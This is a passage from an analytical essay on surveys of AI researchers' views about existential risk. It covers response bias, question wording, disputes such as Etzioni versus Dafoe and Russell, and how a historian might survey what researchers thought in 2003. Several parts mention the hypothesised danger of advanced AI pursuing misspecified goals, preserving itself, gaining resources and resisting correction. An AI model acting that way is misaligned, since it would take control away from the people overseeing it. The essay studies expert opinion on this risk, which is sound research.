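| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |

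The groups' median dates for human-level AI were only ten years apart, but AGI enthusiasts gave an existential catastrophe three to four times the probability that other AI researchers did. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are therefore a poor substitute for opinions about danger, although most early surveys asked only about timing. When asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46 per cent of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), while none of the most-cited authors did.

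Müller and Bostrom's best-known figure is that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Two-thirds of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or both men had organised or hosted. Without them, the figure falls to about 20 per cent, and the average estimate for existential catastrophe falls from 18 to about 7 per cent. Someone who believed there was even a 7 per cent chance of humanity ending would have good reason to take the risk seriously.

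But an average doesn't show how the answers were spread. All 29 of the most-cited authors might have said 8 per cent, or two might have said 100 per cent and the rest about 1 per cent. The raw answers, which Müller and Bostrom put online, could show which is closer to the truth.

Low response rates add to the doubt. Nine out of ten members of the Greek association did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. No question covered how a bad outcome might happen, so even the AGI group's 24 per cent may include war and misuse as well as badly stated goals.

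### Why a collection of forecasts does not represent the field

There are no surveys from the early 2000s, and individuals' published forecasts are a poor substitute, as Muehlhauser's review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy shows. He found that few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because the field had learned from the failure of its early promises. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge for narrow commercial tasks. Only three of the forecasts he examined date from between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate the growth of computing power.

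The collection contains 65 forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser traced 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4, and 23, about a third of the collection, to Kruel's interviews. These three sources account for about 70 per cent of the forecasts.

Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compiled the forecasts, and Muehlhauser thinks that people with other contacts, such as in machine learning, might have found quite different ones. The 18 futurists also read and answered one another for years, so their forecasts are not independent. Researchers who expected nothing dramatic may have had less reason to publish a date. Muehlhauser raises this possibility about the field's first decades, when most AI papers included no forecast, and it applies at least as well to 2003.

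Published sources can also make a view seem more recent than it is. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for McCarthy's estimate of five to 500 years was a 1977 article, but McCarthy had given Michie the same range in his 1972 letter.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports no visible difference between experts' and non-experts' published forecasts of when AI would arrive. This is a reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy, but it doesn't show what experts who made no forecast believed.

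### Carrying the results back to 2003

AI@50 is the best starting point because it took place only a year after the period ended. If AI researchers in 2003 thought like the people who voted there, between about half and four-fifths of them would have said that machine simulation of human thought was more than 50 years away or would never happen. The range is wide because the voters' answers varied greatly with the wording of the question. The true uncertainty is greater, since the audience was not a random sample and included students and a few theoreticians.

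An informal poll by Robin Hanson also supports this. From about 2012, he asked around ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, a period that includes the early 2000s. AI Impacts reports that, excluding those whose subfields had already reached human level, nearly all said 10 per cent of the way or less. Only one of the six who commented on the pace saw any acceleration. At 10 per cent every twenty years, reaching human-level ability would take 200 years in total.

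People who expect such a long wait have a reason not to worry. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave that reason in 1963 when discussing what people would do if machines became more intelligent than humans and began to take over. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that "this bridge is a long way in the future", if anyone ever has to cross it. A Dartmouth voter who chose "more than 50 years" may have reasoned the same way, or may never have considered what would happen afterwards.

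Opinions about danger in the early 2000s are much harder to infer from surveys taken at other times. We can't interpolate between 1972 and 2013, because Michie asked for a word and Müller and Bostrom asked for percentages. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent might call it either "substantial" or "negligible". Expectations about human-level AI also didn't move steadily in one direction. About 60 per cent of Michie's respondents expected it within 50 years, compared with between 19 and 49 per cent at Dartmouth, depending on the question. By 2013 the median estimate among the most-cited authors was a 50 per cent chance by 2050, only 37 years away. The definitions differ, but the early 2000s may have been a low point. If worry depends on how soon people expect such machines, fewer AI researchers may have taken the risk seriously in 2003 than in either 1972 or 2013.

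Many of the 29 most-cited authors were probably working in AI in 2003, since Müller and Bostrom describe that group as senior and older than the average academic. But they gave their views as of 2013, and nobody asked them when they had first thought about the subject. On the evidence of these surveys alone, the share of AI researchers who had considered the risk by 2005 could be anything from a few per cent to well over half.

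The rest of the AI@50 votes might narrow that range. Müller and Bostrom were studying opinions about risk and had good reason to print any answers about danger, which suggests that none of the first day's twelve questions asked about it. The organisers asked 27 more questions over the other two days, but Müller and Bostrom printed none of those results.

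## Why do surveys of AI researchers give such different answers?

In the summer of 2024, a group at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

The previous autumn, AI Impacts had asked AI researchers how likely advances in AI were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47 per cent of those who received this question gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

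Most of the gap between the UCL and AI Impacts figures comes from how the two teams designed their surveys. People can quote the UCL figure to argue that the danger is exaggerated, or the AI Impacts figure to argue that it is urgent. Anyone surveying researchers about what they thought in 2003 would face the same design choices.

### How both results can be true

The UCL group asked researchers to describe one worry in their own words, then sorted the 3,718 comments by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per comment. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, then misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1). Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent, which is less small than it sounds because even the most common worry came from only about one researcher in ten.

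The existential risk category is also narrow. O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted alignment and control (4.0 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Someone worried about a superintelligence with a misspecified objective could have been counted under any of these. Together with existential risk, they add up to 12 per cent, but the combined share could be lower because some comments may appear in more than one category.

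AI Impacts asked researchers for a probability, so they didn't have to choose between worries. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, expect it to be decades away if it happens at all, and worry more about the fake videos people are making now. When AI Impacts asked about the overall effect of advanced AI, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If the same people had answered both surveys, the results would be consistent if only about one in eleven of that 38 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry.

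The two surveys gave similar results where their questions overlapped. AI Impacts also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information came first, and 86 per cent said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI "with its goals not set right" came seventh. Both groups of respondents were optimistic on the whole. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 68 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

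Still, it is a little odd to believe that humanity has a one in ten chance of being wiped out but worry more about fake news. Some respondents may have written "10" just because they couldn't rule extinction out. In terms of the five meanings, AI Impacts got people to *state* a view. The UCL question comes closer to showing who *took the risk seriously*, but it misses everyone who ranked the risk second. A researcher could have answered either question without having *considered* the argument beforehand.

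O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their figures for priorities don't establish that, since 51 per cent of the same respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and only 24 per cent disagreed. But the open question brought out thoughts that a tick-box question would have missed. One person wrote that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, as in the films, but about how people would use much stupider systems. This person had at least heard of the risk and had a view on it, but the comment counts only as a worry about malicious use.

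### Who counts as an AI researcher?

The surveys since 2016 have drawn on different populations as well as asking different questions.

| Year | People asked | Answers | Question about danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 | Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad | Median 5% |
| 2016 | Fellows of the AAAI | 80, or 41% | None, only when superintelligence would arrive | None |
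| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 of 2,652 | Chance of an extremely bad effect | Median 2% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738, or 17% | Chance of an extremely bad effect | Median 5% |
| 2022 | Authors at conferences on language processing | 327 of 6,323 | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
| 2023 | Computer science professors | 216 | How optimistic are you about where AI will end up? | 17% pessimistic |
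| 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 of 18,459 | Chance of an extremely bad effect | Median 5% |
| 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 used, from 99,516 invited | What one thing most worries you? | 3% existential risk |

AI Impacts sent its 2023 invitations to people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. The UCL group searched the AI categories of a website where researchers post papers before peer review and found 165,226 authors, more than seven times as many as AI Impacts had collected. Some were scientists who applied AI tools in other subjects, or social scientists who studied AI.

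The choice of conference seems to matter little. In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues to the two it had used before, and respondents from the new venues gave much the same answers as the others. The region where respondents took their first degree matters more. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10 per cent among those who studied in Asia and 5 per cent among those who studied in Europe or North America.

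The largest differences are between professions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked whether catastrophic risks from AI were overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample, so their average is rough, but the gap is very wide. A survey that recruited at safety workshops would therefore get mainly safety researchers' opinions. Almost nobody worked as a safety researcher in 2003, but the results of a survey then could have depended on whether it included people like Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI outside any university or company.

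### Who answers?

Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them. This creates a risk of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. For the first survey in AI Impacts' series, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers and received 352 answers. Suppose that half of those who answered, 176 people, held a certain view. The other 1,282 people said nothing. If none of them held the view, the share among everyone contacted was

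176 ÷ 1,634 = 11 per cent

and if all of them held it, the share was

(176 + 1,282) ÷ 1,634 = 89 per cent

The survey can't narrow the range further without more assumptions. A larger survey helps only if a larger proportion of people answer. The UCL group received more comments than any other team in the table, but from less than 4 per cent of the people it invited, so by the same reasoning, the share who would have named existential risk could be anything from 0.1 to 96 per cent.

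The extremes are hard to believe. To reach 11 per cent, everyone who held the view would have to answer the survey, along with only 12 per cent of everyone else. It is more realistic to suppose that people who hold the view are somewhat more likely to answer. If s is the share among respondents and people with the view are r times as likely to answer as people without it, then

true share = s ÷ [s + r × (1 − s)]

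If s is 50 per cent and r is 2, the true share is 33 per cent. In the 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, so s is 38 per cent. The true share falls to 23 per cent if such people were twice as likely to answer as others, and to 17 per cent if three times as likely. Even if none of the researchers who didn't answer AI Impacts' email held this view, the share would be between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone contacted. Non-response could therefore have exaggerated the concern considerably in that survey, but it can't by itself bring the figure down to UCL's 3 per cent.

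In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and their colleagues tried to reduce the bias from who chose to respond by keeping their survey to 12 minutes, promising confidentiality and not mentioning the survey's content in the invitation. They then used public information to compare their respondents with 399 researchers who had not answered. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. The team concluded that these characteristics had not caused a large bias, but could not rule out a bias from something they hadn't measured.

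In 2023, AI Impacts first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money answered at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The differences between respondents and a sample of 589 non-respondents were larger than in 2016. People in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to answer as the average person contacted. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues similarly found in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that respondents to the 2019 survey were more often academics and tended to have published less, or less influential, work.

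These differences probably didn't change the results much. In 2023, academics and people in industry gave the same median chance of extinction, 5 per cent. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

A more worrying possibility is that people answered because the subject interested them, which can't be checked on public websites. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who had attended AGI conferences answered at more than twice the rate of the most-cited AI authors. Interest is also correlated with opinion. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9 per cent among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it.

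Grace and colleagues point out that only 10 per cent of their respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have dominated the survey. But if such people made up only, say, 4 per cent of the field, interest would still have affected who answered, and the survey can't show whether this happened.

### How much do wording and order matter?

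In 2023, AI Impacts used four versions of its question about extinction. Every respondent received the first version in the table, and random groups also received one of the others.

| What respondents estimated | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 38% |
| Chance that advances in AI cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 47% |
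| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes this | 51% |
| Chance that advances in AI cause this within 100 years | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet a larger share of respondents gave it a probability of at least 10 per cent. Different people answered the two questions, and with groups of about 660 and 1,320, a difference of four percentage points could be due to chance.

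Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 38 and 47 per cent. In the first version, people had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which should have made catastrophe seem more likely. But they also had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, three of them good or neutral, which may have reminded them of the alternatives to catastrophe. The first version also left out disempowerment, which some people may fear without thinking it is as bad as extinction.

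Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of dates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected machines to take over late. Thinking about hard cases first may have made full automation seem more remote. However, order may not be the whole explanation, because only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

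The form of the answer also affects the forecast. People who named the year in which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who gave probabilities for fixed future years.

In the most extreme case, which Grace and colleagues cite, Ezra Karger and others asked members of the public with college degrees to estimate existential risks from AI. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and the answers to different versions differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. But someone who wants to say "very unlikely" still has to choose a figure, and may write 1 or 5 per cent if nothing reminds them that one in 100,000 is an option.

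AI Impacts' 2023 survey also contains results that could support opposite headlines. In one question, 55 per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. But when the survey summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

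Russell's argument is about misspecified objectives, so this question is closer to the historical dispute than any question about extinction. Respondents generally did not think that working on the problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Many researchers in 2023 therefore thought the problem was important but did not think they should change what they worked on. If researchers in 2003 thought the same, their publications would contain little sign of it.

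### Do respondents know the arguments?

A researcher can give a probability of extinction without knowing why anyone expects it. Field asked people how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", which covers Omohundro's 2008 argument that machines will tend to preserve themselves and gain resources.

Of those surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had *heard of* it.) By comparison, 47 per cent knew the AI alignment problem well or fairly well, and only 2 per cent were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

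People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

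That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Roughly 23 people knew the term well or fairly well, and up to ten of them could have been safety researchers, who learn such terms at work and probably took the job because they were worried about the risks.

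Field also gave each person one of four short texts to read, including extracts from Bill Joy's *Wired* essay and from one by Russell. Opinions changed only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance. This is at most weak evidence that ignorance isn't the main reason for scepticism, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading is unlikely to change many experts' minds.

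People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Most of Field's respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. They may have worked the idea out themselves, met it under another name or simply agreed with a statement that sounded plausible. A survey about 2003 would have to describe the argument, because few researchers then shared any vocabulary for it.

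Some respondents also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. The two views are compatible if the danger is real but smaller than people say.

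### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who had written the 1994 paper on safe software agents with Daniel Weld, polled the AAAI's fellows, a group of its distinguished members. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that 80 fellows replied, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

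Etzioni was replying to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to news coverage of the risk. He complained that Bostrom had relied on surveys as evidence of when human-level AI would arrive, and thought his own poll refuted them. He asked the fellows only when people would achieve superintelligence. Most (67.5 per cent) chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter evidently chose "never", leaving six people (7.5 per cent) who expected it within 25 years. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

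The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known campaigners on the risk as unconcerned. Dafoe and Russell compared this to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also noted that Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

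Dafoe and Russell were right that people who expect superintelligence to be distant may or may not be worried about it, so a question about dates cannot show who is worried. They also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, which asked about danger. More than half of the most-cited authors in that survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad effect at 15 per cent or more. This gives some idea of how the answers were spread, but the group had only 29 people, and "bad" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

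Etzioni's inference would be better as a claim about priorities. In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet at least 19 per cent of the sample must have agreed with both that statement and the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Expecting AGI to be far off is therefore some evidence of low concern, but not proof of it.

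In a response published below the article on 2 November 2016, Etzioni said that he and his critics agreed on three things: they should avoid personal attacks, claims about the risk should rest on data, and the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that his own poll had supplied data. He acknowledged that they still disagreed on many details and wrote that "time will tell". He did not answer the objection that a question about dates could not show what people thought about danger.

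### Criticism of AI Impacts

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several objections to the 2023 survey, one of which concerns funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and often treats AI as a threat to human survival. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the survey. Some researchers suspect that the movement influenced the questions.

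Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. He argued that this assumption would let almost any result support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the survey did not say how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that asking experts for a probability conceals how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

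Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answered that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. On bias, she said she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments *against* expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed.

The funding is a reason to examine the questions closely, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. Dietterich's refusal is more troubling, because it shows how sceptics could have dropped out. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them had left for Dietterich's reasons and would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent, counting them would lower the share giving at least 10 per cent only from 38 to 32 per cent. People who never opened the survey could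 have had a much larger effect, but most of them had not seen the questions, so they could not have objected to the wording.

Van Erven's objection is especially relevant to the history because, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, a high figure may reflect fears of war or misuse rather than of a misspecified objective. Only one version of AI Impacts' question specified a loss of control, and it did so without specifying the cause.

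Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suggested that junior researchers would be more likely to reply. The figures for highly cited authors support her, but they also suggest that this had little effect on the answers. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. Including them might well change the result, because researchers who publish there have thought more than most about harm from AI, though often about discrimination and privacy rather than extinction.

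AI Impacts has since conducted a fourth survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the 2024 results, and its subtitle describes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

### Asking researchers today about 2000 to 2005

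A new survey could cover the early 2000s directly. The best sample would be people who published at the main AI and machine-learning conferences between 2000 and 2005. A sample of today's researchers would miss people who have left the field, and a sample of people known for their views on AI risk would repeat the fault of Scott Alexander's list. Some of the people sampled will have died or be impossible to find, and whoever runs the survey should count them as missing rather than replace them with people who are easier to reach.

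A historian would learn more by choosing a small random sample and pursuing it hard than by emailing everyone. Suppose the conferences had 4,000 authors. If the historian emailed them all and 15 per cent replied, that would give 600 answers. If half of those said they had considered the risk, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent. If the historian instead chose 600 authors at random and used payments, letters and phone calls to get answers from 70 per cent, that would give only 420 answers. But if half of those said yes, the range would shrink to between 35 and 65 per cent, plus about 5 points either way for sampling error.

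The invitation should mention the history of AI but not its dangers. The historian could also offer a larger payment to a randomly chosen half of the sample. If more of that half replied, and a smaller share of those who replied said they had considered the risk, this would suggest that the smaller payment had mainly attracted people interested in the subject.

The survey should start with an open question, such as what long-term consequences of AI, if any, the person remembers discussing at the time. The description of a machine that pursues a badly stated goal and prevents people from correcting it should come later, because reading it may make the idea feel familiar. Separate questions could then cover each of the five meanings, including what the person thought was right or wrong with the argument and whom they told.

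People who say they considered the argument should also be asked whether they published anything about it, and if not, why not. Their answers would show how likely someone who had considered it was to publish, which any inference from silence depends on. If 100 people said they had considered it and 3 of them had published, the chance would be 3 per cent. But if 40 of the 100 were mistaken and had only considered it later, the true figure would be 3 out of 60, or 5 per cent.

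To find out how often people make this mistake, the survey could include an invented argument that nobody was discussing in 2003. Suppose that 20 per cent claim to have considered the invented argument, and 50 per cent claim to have considered the real one. If people who had not considered the real argument are equally likely to claim that they had, and everyone who had considered it says so, the true share is

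(0.50 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 37.5 per cent

Both assumptions are doubtful. The real argument is now famous, so people may be more likely to falsely remember it than an invented one. Others will have forgotten a lunch conversation from more than twenty years ago, which would make the estimate too low.

People probably remember particular events most accurately, such as reading Joy's essay or teaching from Russell and Norvig's second edition. A syllabus or lecture slides could confirm these memories. People are more likely to misremember when they first had an idea. Someone who first considered the paperclip machine when Bostrom's book came out in 2014 may now believe they did so ten years earlier.

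If researchers were asked today what they thought in the early 2000s, their answers about probabilities, reasons and levels of worry would be the least reliable, because hindsight bias and later events could change all of them. Their present opinions don't show what they thought then either. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55 per cent of respondents who had begun a PhD by 2003 gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, close to the 58 per cent for all respondents. Grace and colleagues did not ask this group what they would have said twenty years earlier, and a number recalled today would be weak evidence without a record from the time.

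Some of those records exist, such as messages posted to mailing lists in the early 2000s. The historian could ask the people who wrote them what they thought then, before showing them their old messages, and count how often memory and message disagreed. List members cared more about the subject than most researchers and may remember it better, so their error rate would probably be lower than that of the field as a whole. The historian could ask other respondents for an old email or a page of notes, and separately report the answers that came with one.
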